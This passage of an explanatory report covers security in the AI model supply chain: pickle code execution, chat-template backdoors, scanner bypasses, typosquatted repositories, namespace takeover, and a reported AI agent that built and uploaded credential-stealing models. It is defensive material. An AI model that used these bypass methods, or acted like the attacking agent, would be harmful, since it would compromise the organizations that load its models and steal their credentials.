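# Security of the AI supply chain: how models are exchanged, hosted and deployed, and where protections are missing

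## The routes by which a model reaches an enterprise

The AI supply chain is the series of organizations and software that an AI model passes through between the developer that trains it and the firm that uses it. It includes public download sites, volunteers who convert models into other formats, cloud companies and makers of serving software. Each handles the model, or the text that customers send to it, and so has some opportunity to read, copy, alter or replace what it handles. Supply chain security means limiting those opportunities and detecting their misuse.

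The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. Developers release some as open-weight models, which means anyone may download the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Developers keep the weights of closed models secret, and customers use these models through a service or under an arrangement meant to prevent copying.

A bank might want a model to summarize loan applications, which contain salaries, account numbers and copies of identity documents. The summaries would influence who gets credit. The bank can download an open-weight model, call a developer's own service over the internet, call a cloud company's service, or install a closed model in its own data center. This choice determines which outsiders the bank has to trust and what it has to trust them with.

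### What a model artifact contains

People speak of "a model" as if it were one thing, but a developer ships a bundle. The usual term for the whole bundle is the model artifact. It has these parts:

- The weights are data. The file around them may be more than that: pickle, Python's object-saving format, can run code when someone opens a file, while safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a description of their layout.
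- The configuration gives the model's dimensions and type, so that the loading software can rebuild the network before it fills in the weights. It is normally data.
- The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes, and turns tokens back into text. It is mostly a vocabulary and a set of rules, though some models come with tokenizer code.
- The chat template turns a conversation into the single text that the model receives. It is a short program.
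- Bundled code, usually in Python, defines parts of the model that standard libraries do not yet include. It is a program with far wider powers than a template.
- Evaluation material, datasets and deployment instructions, which *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) also counts among the possible contents of a repository, are mostly inert, although a person who follows the instructions runs whatever commands they contain.

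Chat templates are easy to overlook because they resemble formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and that they run on every call, before the model processes the user's text. The example in Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* loops over the messages and prints the role and content of each. In a properly isolated engine, a template cannot open files or start programs, but it can still add text to what the model reads, and it can be written to do so only when a certain phrase appears.

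Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that some models are bundled with code because a configuration file cannot fully describe them. A configuration file was enough for early neural networks, which used standard layers. But a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions has to ship the code that applies it, or every user must write it themselves. This code runs with the full privileges of the person who loads the model. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the user must first switch on the trust_remote_code option. It is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises switching it on only for trusted repositories whose code the user has read.

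A model's parts may arrive as separate files or as one. GGUF, a single-file format for models run locally, stores a header, metadata that usually includes the chat template, a list of the weight arrays, and the weights themselves, in that order. Fogel and colleagues write such an artifact as M = (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template. Replacing T with another template T′ produces a different artifact with identical weights, so a check that covers only θ will still pass.

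### The four routes

The bank's first option is to download an open-weight model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and run it on its own computers. The bank then holds the weights, which anyone else can also download. The prompts, meaning the texts that its staff and systems send to the model, stay on its machines. The developer, the hub's operator, anyone who gains access to the developer's account, and whoever converted the file can all change the model before the bank downloads it. The person who converted the file is often a stranger. According to Fogel and colleagues, developers typically release full-precision weights, while the ecosystem relies heavily on community members for quantized GGUF files, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model is smaller and easier to run. The bank may therefore download a file that carries a familiar developer's name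 but comes from an account it knows nothing about.

As long as the software keeps using the downloaded copy, only the bank's administrators or an intruder can change the files it uses. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the default version is "main", the current state of the repository, but a user can specify an exact commit (a fixed snapshot) instead. If the bank keeps the default, it may receive changed files the next time its software contacts the hub.

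Some enterprises get models through a cloud company's catalog instead of directly from the hub. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* describes one such arrangement between Hugging Face and Microsoft's Azure cloud, which restricts trust_remote_code, requires safetensors and scans a model before it enters the customer's account. According to the paper, such catalogs are becoming more common because raw artifacts often lack the assurances that a production system needs. The paper also argues that the same file deserves stricter treatment once a firm serves it in production or builds it into regulated work, and the bank intends to do both. With a catalog, the bank still runs the model itself but relies on the catalog's checks. If it runs the model in that cloud, it also relies on the cloud company as host.

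The second route is the developer's own API, which lets the bank's software send prompts over the internet and receive answers. The developer holds the weights, and its servers receive every prompt in readable form because the model has to process the text. A contract can restrict what the developer stores and which employees may look at it, but the bank cannot observe whether the developer complies. The developer can also replace or adjust the model at any time. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal for recording a model's history in checkable form, lists the risk that a provider may serve a smaller model than the customer expects. It also notes that model developers often use outside computing providers to run their systems. A bank that signs with a developer may therefore depend on a cloud company it did not choose.

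On the third route, the bank calls a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, in which a cloud company runs models for customers. The weights are stored on the cloud company's machines, and the prompts are there too while the model processes them. How the provider arranges its accounts determines whether the developer's staff can see the prompts and whether the cloud company's staff can see the weights. Both the developer and the cloud company can change the model, since the developer supplies new versions and the cloud company decides what its servers load. Many banks already keep customer records with a cloud company, so for them this route may not give the data to another company.

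The fourth route brings a closed model into the bank's own data center. The prompts stay inside as long as the developer's software sends nothing out. The weights, the developer's most valuable asset, are on hardware that the bank controls, so an administrator with access to the machine's memory or disks could copy them. Developers can respond with contracts, encryption, or confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the host's owner from reading it. The developer prepares updates and the bank installs them. The bank's administrators could also alter the model's files unless the developer has locked them.

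### What each route puts at stake

Five properties matter in the comparison. Confidentiality of weights means nobody copies the weights without the developer's permission. This property does not apply to an open-weight model unless the bank trains the downloaded model further on its loan files. The resulting weights are then the bank's own secret and may reveal information about its customers. Confidentiality of customer data means only people and systems the bank has approved can read prompts and answers.

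Integrity means that the bank is using the artifact exactly as its maker released it. Provenance is a checkable record of where a model came from and what was done to it. If the maker is the attacker, a file can arrive exactly as it was uploaded and still contain something harmful, and only a record of its origin and history gives the bank grounds for judging it. That record has to cover more than the downloaded files. Spoczynski and colleagues count the training data among a model's artifacts, and a downloaded repository need not include any. Ordinary software has a standard for this kind of record, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which traces a program cryptographically from build to deployment. Fogel and colleagues find no equivalent guarantee for the templates in open-weight models.

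Availability means that the bank can use the model when it needs to. The bank can lose that access if there is an outage, if the developer retires a version, or if a hub removes a repository.

For each property, the first column of the table lists the party the developer has to trust, and the other columns list the party the bank has to trust.

| Route | Confidentiality of weights | Confidentiality of customer data | Integrity | Provenance | Availability |
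|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from a hub | Nobody: the weights are public | The bank itself, and its cloud host if it rents machines | Developer, converter and hub; after download, the bank | Developer, converter and the hub's account records | The hub until download; then the bank |
| Developer's API | The developer itself, and any cloud company it rents from | Developer, and any cloud company it rents from | Developer, and any cloud company it rents from | Developer | Developer, and any cloud company it rents from |
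| Managed model service | Cloud company | Cloud company; also the developer if it has access | Developer and cloud company | Developer and cloud company | Cloud company; developer for continued supply |
| Closed model on the bank's premises | The bank | The bank, and the developer's software | Developer; after installation, the bank | Developer | The bank; developer for licenses and updates |

Downloading the model gives the bank the most control over its customers' data, but it is also the route on which the most outsiders could have altered the model. Siddiq and colleagues describe how each group involved can assume that another has checked it. Users trust the hub's defaults, and a good reputation or a high download count strengthens that trust. The hub's operators trust contributors to publish safely, while contributors rely on the hub to isolate and verify what they upload.

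The list for the API is shorter because one company is responsible for almost everything. This makes the contract easier to write, but it also makes a failure harder to contain. The first and fourth routes keep the text of the loan files on the bank's premises, but the bank has to provide its own hardware and staff. On the first route, it also has to find out what it has downloaded.

Spoczynski and colleagues, who are less trusting than most buyers, treat hubs, computing providers and model makers as possible attackers who may work together. This is a design assumption, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen. It still shows why a promise from any one party in the table is weaker than something the bank can check itself.

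### Hashes, signatures and encryption

The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit fingerprint regardless of the file's size. If any byte changes, the fingerprint changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The bank computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one the developer published. A match means that the download is identical to the file used to compute the published hash, but it does not establish who made that file. The check offers little protection if the published hash is on the same page as the file, because an intruder could replace both.

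A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a signer. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. It then computes the artifact's hash and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The bank still has to know that the public key belongs to the developer, and it has to carry out the check. Spoczynski and colleagues describe a malicious hub that presents a model with a signature made for a different one. Verification exposes the mismatch, but software that skips this step loads the model anyway. A valid signature also does not prove that the contents are harmless, because a dishonest developer can sign a harmful model.

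Encryption keeps data secret only at the stage where it is applied. Encryption at rest scrambles files on a disk, so a thief who takes the disk cannot read them. Encryption in transit scrambles data moving between two computers, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read it. Neither hides the weights or the prompt from the operator of the machine that runs the model, because an ordinary server decrypts both into memory before it computes an answer. Encryption in use keeps the memory encrypted while the processor works. For the bank on the second or third route, the first two kinds protect the loan files from third parties, but only encryption in use could protect them from the company that runs the server.

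### The size and ownership of the main hub

Hugging Face, the largest site for distributing open models, has grown quickly. Siddiq and colleagues report that it had around 2.1 million models in January 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that a scan on November 26, 2026 by malspark, a publisher of malware research, covered 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models. If the two figures count the same thing, the hub grew by more than half in under eleven months.

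These numbers overstate the variety of models, since many repositories hold copies or conversions of the same one. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. Those repositories contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so most carry a template that also appears elsewhere. Chat templates are short programs, and a security team could review a few thousand of them by hand, which would be impossible for three million repositories.

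In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced an agreement to buy the model hub Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, subject to regulatory approval. According to the announcement, more than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies use the platform. NVIDIA also promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA chips to use it.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by December 4, 2026, and still needed regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia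 exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) calls this an investigation into the deal. NDTV more cautiously reports inquiries about the purchase, alongside a longer investigation of Nvidia's conduct, and notes that the department routinely seeks companies' views on proposed mergers.

A sale would change who sets the hub's rules for accounts, scanning and removal, but it would leave the files on the hub unchanged. The bank relies on those rules when it takes the first route. NVIDIA describes itself as the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models there. For those models, the developer and the hub, which the table lists as separate parties, would become one company.

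## Model files that run code when they are opened

A malicious model can run commands when the bank's software loads it, which means opening the files and rebuilding the model in memory. These commands can read passwords, copy customer records or install other programs before anyone has sent the model a prompt. Copying a downloaded model to a disk without loading it does no harm.

### How a pickle file runs code

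Python's pickle format can save almost any object, including objects that need code to rebuild them. A pickle file therefore contains a list of instructions, and Python carries them out in order when it opens the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the part of Python that does this as a small virtual machine with a stack, a pile of values that the instructions add to and take from. Loading the weights of an honest model goes roughly like this:

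1. An import instruction gives the name of a Python function, such as one that reads weights from a file. Python finds the function and puts it on the stack.
2. The next instructions put the function's arguments on the stack. Here that is the name of the weights file.
3. The REDUCE instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.
4. Further instructions fill in the object's details, and STOP returns the finished object to the program that opened the file.

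An attacker only has to change the name in step 1 to that of the function that passes commands to the operating system, and the argument in step 2 to a command. Step 3 then runs that command. Python is working as designed, because the format rebuilds objects by calling functions. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

The security company Rapid7 describes a malicious pickle file on Hugging Face that checked the machine's processor type, downloaded a Linux program from the same account, made it executable and started it. The program then tried to contact the attacker's server.

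Pickle is still common among older models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. The methods differ, since Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions while Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files, but such a large gap suggests that people who publish new models are abandoning pickle while old files stay in use. Some of the new pickle files are also very popular, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

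### What safetensors removes and what it leaves open

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement. A safetensors file starts with a number that gives the length of the header, a text that lists each array of weights with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The loading software reads the header and copies each stretch of numbers into an array of the stated shape. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. A programming error in the loader could still make loading unsafe, but Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

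The protection covers only the weights file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that when only weights are shared, users must instead trust the model's architecture, custom layers, preprocessing and software libraries, which they have to get separately. The weights themselves can also make a model misbehave, as can a malicious chat template.

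Developers who convert a model to safetensors tend to keep the pickle version in the same repository for older software. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.70 billion monthly downloads of repositories that held both. A bank that sees a safetensors file in a repository still has to make sure that its software loads that file and not the pickle.

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch, the main software framework for developing models, uses pickle for its model files. To make this safer, its developers added a weights-only mode in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in version 2.6. In this mode PyTorch still carries out the file's instructions, but they can import only functions on a short allowlist. A file that imports the function for running operating system commands fails to load.

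The mode also refuses many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but must decide for themselves which are safe.

Some library makers avoid the problem by switching the mode off. Kellas and colleagues found this in flair, a library for text processing, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports it in NVIDIA's NeMo. When Liu and colleagues reported the risk to NVIDIA, the company accepted that the issue was valid but said it was "currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable", and put it on a list for review a year later. A bank with the latest PyTorch may therefore still load files without restrictions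 because of another library it has installed.

Attacks can also succeed when the restriction is on. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research showing that PyTorch's weights-only mode and a similar setting in Keras, another framework, do not always stop attacks and may give users a false sense of security. They also tested one PyTorch flaw, CVE-2025-32434 (a CVE number identifies a flaw in a public register). The flaw allowed only part of one of the four attacks they tried, and the malicious model acted after loading, when it computed an answer. Qin and colleagues, however, know of no attack that gets past PyTorch's current allowlist by combining only approved functions, although attackers have done this with other software.

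Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce refusals by giving each library its own allowlist. Their tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to find which classes and functions its models need, then blocks everything else while a model loads. It loaded 79.8% of 252 benign models and stopped all 84 malicious ones, adding about 2.62% to the loading time. PyTorch's mode loaded 22% fewer of the benign models. PickleBall's failures were concentrated, however. Qin and colleagues note that it rejected 36 of the 51 models from the YOLO family, which recognizes objects in images. A firm that depends on such a family would probably turn the protection off.

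### TensorFlow and Keras models as programs

A model can access a machine's files and network even if its framework does not use pickle. TensorFlow, Google's framework, saves a model as a graph of operations, and its security documentation describes models as programs. Some of these operations read or write files or use the network, because training and debugging require it.

Scanners look for operations with obvious names. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) therefore searched for less obvious ones. They had a language model examine TensorFlow's source code for operations that developers can save inside a model and that read or write files, or send or receive data, then checked the results by hand. One operation, meant for building datasets from fixed-length records, can read other files on the machine. A printing operation can add text to a file, and a debugging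 operation can send data to another computer.

Two demonstration models used such operations. One read a file and sent its contents to the attacker's server when the victim asked for a prediction. The other downloaded a script and added it to the user's startup file, because the model had no direct way to run it. A restriction that applies only while a model loads would not stop the first model, which acts only when someone uses it.

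Keras, which runs on top of TensorFlow, has its own file format and a safe mode meant to block embedded code. In early 2025 researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, which let a model run code while loading even with safe mode on. The malicious file exploited the way Keras looks up and creates the components that a model file names, and contained no hidden program. Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI, a security company, but according to Digregorio and colleagues, other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later. Another flaw, CVE-2025-9906, let a model switch safe mode off during loading.

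Digregorio and colleagues found another gap in safe mode. A Keras component called TFSMLayer loads a separate TensorFlow model, and safe mode's restrictions don't apply to that second model. The Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it. Replacing pickle therefore removes one way to run code, but a bank also has to consider what a file can make the loading software do.

### Code in the repository and the trust_remote_code setting

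Attackers can also put malicious code in the Python files bundled with some models. The auto_map entry in a model's configuration file specifies which Python files define the model's classes. If the user has switched on trust_remote_code, the Transformers library downloads and imports those files, which runs their code. This happens before the library reads any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors does not prevent this attack.

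The setting protects users only if the library checks the same files that it later runs. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, failed to do this. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that researchers at Zafran Labs found three ways around the setting and named them FaceHugger. Diffusers loaded a model in two steps:

1. It sent a request to the hub for the configuration and checked whether the model needed custom code. If so, and if the user had not allowed such code, it stopped.
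2. It sent another request for the repository's files and loaded them without repeating the check.

Code that was invisible in step 1 but present in step 2 could therefore run without permission. An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-45804 by showing a harmless configuration in the first request and changing it before the second download. The timing makes the attack harder, and the flaw has the lowest severity score of the three, 7.5 out of 10. Asking for a fixed commit in both requests should close this gap.

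The other two flaws have scores of 8.8 and don't depend on such timing. Both involve custom_pipeline, an option that loads a model's processing steps from code on the hub. With CVE-2026-44827, the attacker names the code file "None.py". Python writes an empty setting as "None", so the name probably works because the check treats the setting as empty while the loader turns it into a file name. CVE-2026-44513 lets code from a hub repository run through the same option even when the user has left trust_remote_code off.

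Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released in early May 2026. Users who cannot update should load only from sources they trust and have audited, and check a downloaded copy for unexpected Python files before opening it. Old versions may remain for a long time in container images, the packaged software environments that firms copy between servers. Diffusers had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026.

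### An AI agent that published malicious models

In November 2026 the security company JFrog reported an attack that combined several of these methods, summarized in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On November 24 a new account published what looked like a modified version of Meta's Llama model. Its auto_map entry pointed to code that collected passwords and access keys from the machine. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of its isolated engine.

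The code sent what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access key stored in the model. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would have let this through. ThreatRoundup advises firms to let servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, based on secrets the agent exposed by mistake. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the model on its own machine, and the code published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list. These showed that the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was part of ARTEX, a system that uses a language model to carry out attacks. JFrog does not know who was directing it. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports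 findings by the security company Check Point that criminals had already used ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates.

PyTorch's default mode would have blocked the pickle files, and the isolated template engine in Transformers would have stopped the chat template, which left trust_remote_code as the way in. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained only code and configuration. Without weights, there was nothing for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is therefore evidence of how easily someone can make such models, but not of how well they work against a firm.

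### How scanners judge a file

Hugging Face and many firms scan models before anyone loads them. A blocklist scanner searches for known dangerous functions. Protect AI's ModelScan mainly works this way. An allowlist scanner, such as Fickling from the security company Trail of Bits, flags every function not on its list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge functions on neither.

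Blocklists and allowlists are both hard to maintain. Python has few plainly dangerous functions, but many ordinary ones call them internally, so a blocklist always has gaps. An allowlist has to include everything that legitimate models need, which changes with every new library.

Liu and colleagues looked for ways an attacker could get past the scanners. A scanner first has to find the pickle instructions, which may be inside an archive or a compressed file. Across five sets of machine-learning software, they found 22 ways that loading a model can open a pickle. The four scanners they tested missed 19 of these entirely. For example, PyTorch still opens an old archive format that it no longer produces, and the scanners did not look inside it. They also found nine kinds of deliberate error that make a scanner crash or stop, seven of which worked against all four scanners.

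The researchers then looked for functions with harmless-sounding names that an attacker could misuse, and found 133 in Python's standard library and three popular add-on libraries. In 2025, Protect AI's online scanner missed 89% of them, and the other scanners tested missed nearly all. Protect AI has since updated its scanner in response to some of the reports, and the Keras team closed one of the loading routes. The maintainers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, replied that the route reported to them was an intended feature.

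Some of the gaps were still open a year later. Qin and colleagues ran current versions of ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven of the loading examples from Liu and colleagues, and none of the three could scan any of them. They also found a new way to hide a dangerous function. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a registry. A malicious file can change the registry first and then use the number, so the function's name never appears as an import. ModelScan passed both of their test files as safe.

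### Following what a model does

DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, is meant to assess what a file does with a function instead of relying on the function's name. The framework finds the pickle instructions in the usual way, then DITTO intercepts them and simulates the risky ones without running them. It records which functions the file imports and how it uses them, then removes the routine steps, which shortens the record by 88.9% on average. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, uses what remains to classify the file as malicious or benign.

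Qin and colleagues compared it with the three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner managed to scan.

| Scanner | Method | Files scanned | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
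| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | Simulation and a language model | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

The comparison somewhat favors DITTO because about two thirds of the files came from the researchers' own search for weaknesses in existing scanners, including 685 that had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. This makes the set harder for the older tools than an ordinary sample. The result also depends on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, but Qin and colleagues describe their tests of this as preliminary.

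Another approach is to load the model in isolation and watch what it does to the machine. Digregorio and colleagues reason that a model has little need to interact with the operating system while it loads. It has to read its own files and reserve memory, but a model stored on the local disk does not need to contact a server. Their tool records the requests the framework makes to the operating system and compares them with a list of normal ones for that framework and stage. They compiled these lists from 600 benign models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Because the tool does not depend on how an attack works internally, it can detect new methods. It caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including those on Keras and TensorFlow.

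The researchers then ran it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and all 23 proved malicious on inspection. This is strong evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but weaker evidence about how many attacks it misses, because nobody inspected the tens of thousands of files that it passed. The researchers also excluded about 12% of the files they had collected, which needed additional software that was not installed. They monitored only the loading stage, although some attacks start only once the model is in use. The tool has no defense against a model that detects the monitoring and does nothing malicious in response.

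The tool's score also depends on what counts as malicious. On a set of models from the PickleBall study, it made no errors under its developers' labels but missed 21 of the 80 files that the older labels mark as malicious. Of those 21, 18 only print a message, which proves that code can run but does no harm. A bank might still want to know about them, since a model that prints a stranger's message does not belong in its systems.

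### Why most alarms are false

Malicious files are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank scans 226,310 files, five of them malicious, with a scanner that catches every malicious file and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The scanner will flag the five malicious files and about 226 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

Digregorio and colleagues found a higher rate of malicious files, 23 among 77,974, or about 3 in 10,000. Even so, DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 546 false alarms in a collection of that size, or about 24 for every malicious file. PickleScan's rate of 28.7% would produce more than 22,000. Both false-positive rates come from a deliberately difficult set of pickle files, so these estimates indicate only the scale of the problem.

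In April 2025 Protect AI reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The figure is old and comes from a company that sells scanning. An "unsafe" finding in such a count means that something in a file matched a scanner's rules, not that anyone confirmed an attack, and one model can have many findings. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that carried Hugging Face's "unsafe" label and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used a common Python function for a legitimate purpose.

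Liu and colleagues warn that people who see many false alarms stop reading them. A bank can limit false alarms by restricting which models it accepts before scanning. If it normally takes only safetensors files and refuses repositories that need their own code, the exceptions may be few enough for staff to read the code and test each model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

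## Fake names, abandoned accounts and attacks on the hub itself

Scanning a model helps only if it is the right model. Most software finds a model by a name such as "organization/model". An attacker can publish under a similar name, take over an abandoned one, or break into the hub that matches names to files.

### How a name leads to files

In "organization/model", the part before the slash is an account on the hub and the part after it is one of that account's repositories. Each time the owner uploads a change, the hub stores a new commit, or snapshot of all the files. When the bank's software loads a model by name, it goes through these steps:

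1. The software sends the hub the name and the version it wants, usually "main".
2. The hub looks up which repository has that name today. If the owner has moved the repository to another account, the hub forwards the request there.
3. The hub looks up which commit "main" currently refers to and sends back the list of files.
4. The software downloads the files it needs and keeps a local copy.

Like a telephone number, the name reaches whoever holds it now, and that may not be the person who held it when a programmer wrote it into the bank's software.

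A commit's identifier, by contrast, is a hash that depends on the files and on all earlier commits, so nobody can alter the files without changing the identifier. Specifying this identifier in step 1 is called pinning. Pinning to a version label such as "v1.0" is weaker, because the owner can move the label to another commit.

The table compares the two ways of asking, for software that contacts the hub instead of using its local copy.

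| Event | Software asks for "main" | Software asks for a pinned commit |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads a new version | It gets the new version | It gets the old version, including any faults |
| A thief uploads altered files from the publisher's account | It gets the altered files | It gets the old files |
| A stranger registers an abandoned name | It gets the stranger's files | The request fails, unless the stranger has republished the original files |
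| The publisher deletes the repository | The request fails | The request fails |
| The model was malicious from the start | It gets the malicious model | It gets the malicious model |
| An intruder at the hub sends different files | It gets the intruder's files | It gets the intruder's files, unless it recomputes the hashes |

A pinned model can also load unpinned code, because its configuration may refer to Python files in a second repository. The Transformers library has a separate setting, code_revision, for pinning those files. A bank can avoid most of these problems by copying the files to its own storage, recording their hashes and loading only that copy, but it still has to choose the right repository to copy from.

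### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine model is at openai/privacy-filter. By May 7 someone had published Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The Hacker News reports that this copycat used OpenAI's description of the model and reached Hugging Face's trending list.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the fake, which the security company discovered. The repository included a Python script, loader.py, that downloaded and ran an infostealer on Windows computers. An infostealer is a program that searches a computer for passwords and other secrets and sends them to an attacker. Victims had to start the script themselves, directly or through start.bat, so the attack needed neither a dangerous weights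 file nor a flaw in the loading software. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to assume that their computer was compromised, and listed other repositories to which the same warning applied.

The fake OpenAI repository had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer's researchers thought these figures were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. A download counter records requests, and an attacker can write a program that sends thousands of them. The inflated activity probably also helped the repository onto the trending list. The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims and to whether a model is safe.

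### Why lookalike names are hard to detect

Typosquatting means publishing under a name that people may mistake for a familiar one. The term comes from ordinary software, where attackers register misspelled versions of popular package names and wait for someone to mistype. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, warned that model hubs could expect the same attack, though it could not yet cite an actual case on a hub.

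Detection tools for ordinary software mostly look for small changes in spelling. According to the study, they will probably catch some fake models and miss others, because they ignore what the parts of a name mean. A tool might count the characters someone must add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. "Model-7b" and "model-8b" are one change apart, but they may be legitimate versions of the same model in different sizes. The fake Privacy Filter replaced "openai" with "open-oss", which takes four changes, and kept the rest of the name. A tool strict enough to flag that fake would also flag many legitimate models.

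The study suggests standard naming rules, which would let a hub automatically check whether a model's name matches its architecture. This check could expose a file named as one type of model that contains another, but not a copy of the genuine model with a malicious script added.

New releases are especially useful to typosquatters. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) argues that the risk may be greater for models than for ordinary packages, because each leading new model creates new niches for attackers. The fake Privacy Filter appeared within weeks of the original, when few people would have known the original's exact address. Descriptions do little to help users tell real models from fakes. The same study found that SpanBERT, a language model with 6.9 million monthly downloads, had no description, while the fake Privacy Filter had a good one copied from OpenAI.

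The safest way to find the right repository is to follow a link from the developer's own website. The bank can then record the exact address in a list of approved models, so its staff never have to search for it.

### Taking over an abandoned name

If an organization deletes its account on a model hub, someone else may be able to register the same account name and create a repository with the same model name. Any software that still uses the old name then downloads the new owner's files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this Model Namespace Reuse, after the namespace, which is the account part of a model's name.

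A transfer can lead to the same result. When a developer moves a model to another account, the hub forwards requests for the old name, so old software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If the old account later disappears and an attacker registers its name, requests go to the attacker instead. SC Media notes that victims may be less likely to become suspicious in this case because the model never becomes unavailable.

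Unit 42 found the problem in thousands of open-source projects and in two large cloud catalogs, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On Vertex AI, the researchers found a model that was still listed as verified even though its account no longer existed. They registered the account name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. SecurityWeek reports that this gave them access to the environment in which Vertex AI ran the model. They also demonstrated the attack on Azure AI Foundry.

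The researchers demonstrated the method but did not show that criminals had used it. A customer who sees a "verified" label in Google's cloud catalog may reasonably think that Google has checked the files, but the catalog fetched whatever files were under that name on the day of deployment. The restrictions in Hugging Face's arrangement with Microsoft make it harder for a new owner to run commands, but no harder to supply weights that make the model misbehave.

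Palo Alto Networks told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts, according to SC Media. The scans should catch names that have been vacant for some time, but they might miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its release, because the account would exist again by the next scan. A catalog that stored the original commit would not have this gap, since the attacker's repository could not offer different files under the same commit identifier.

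### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

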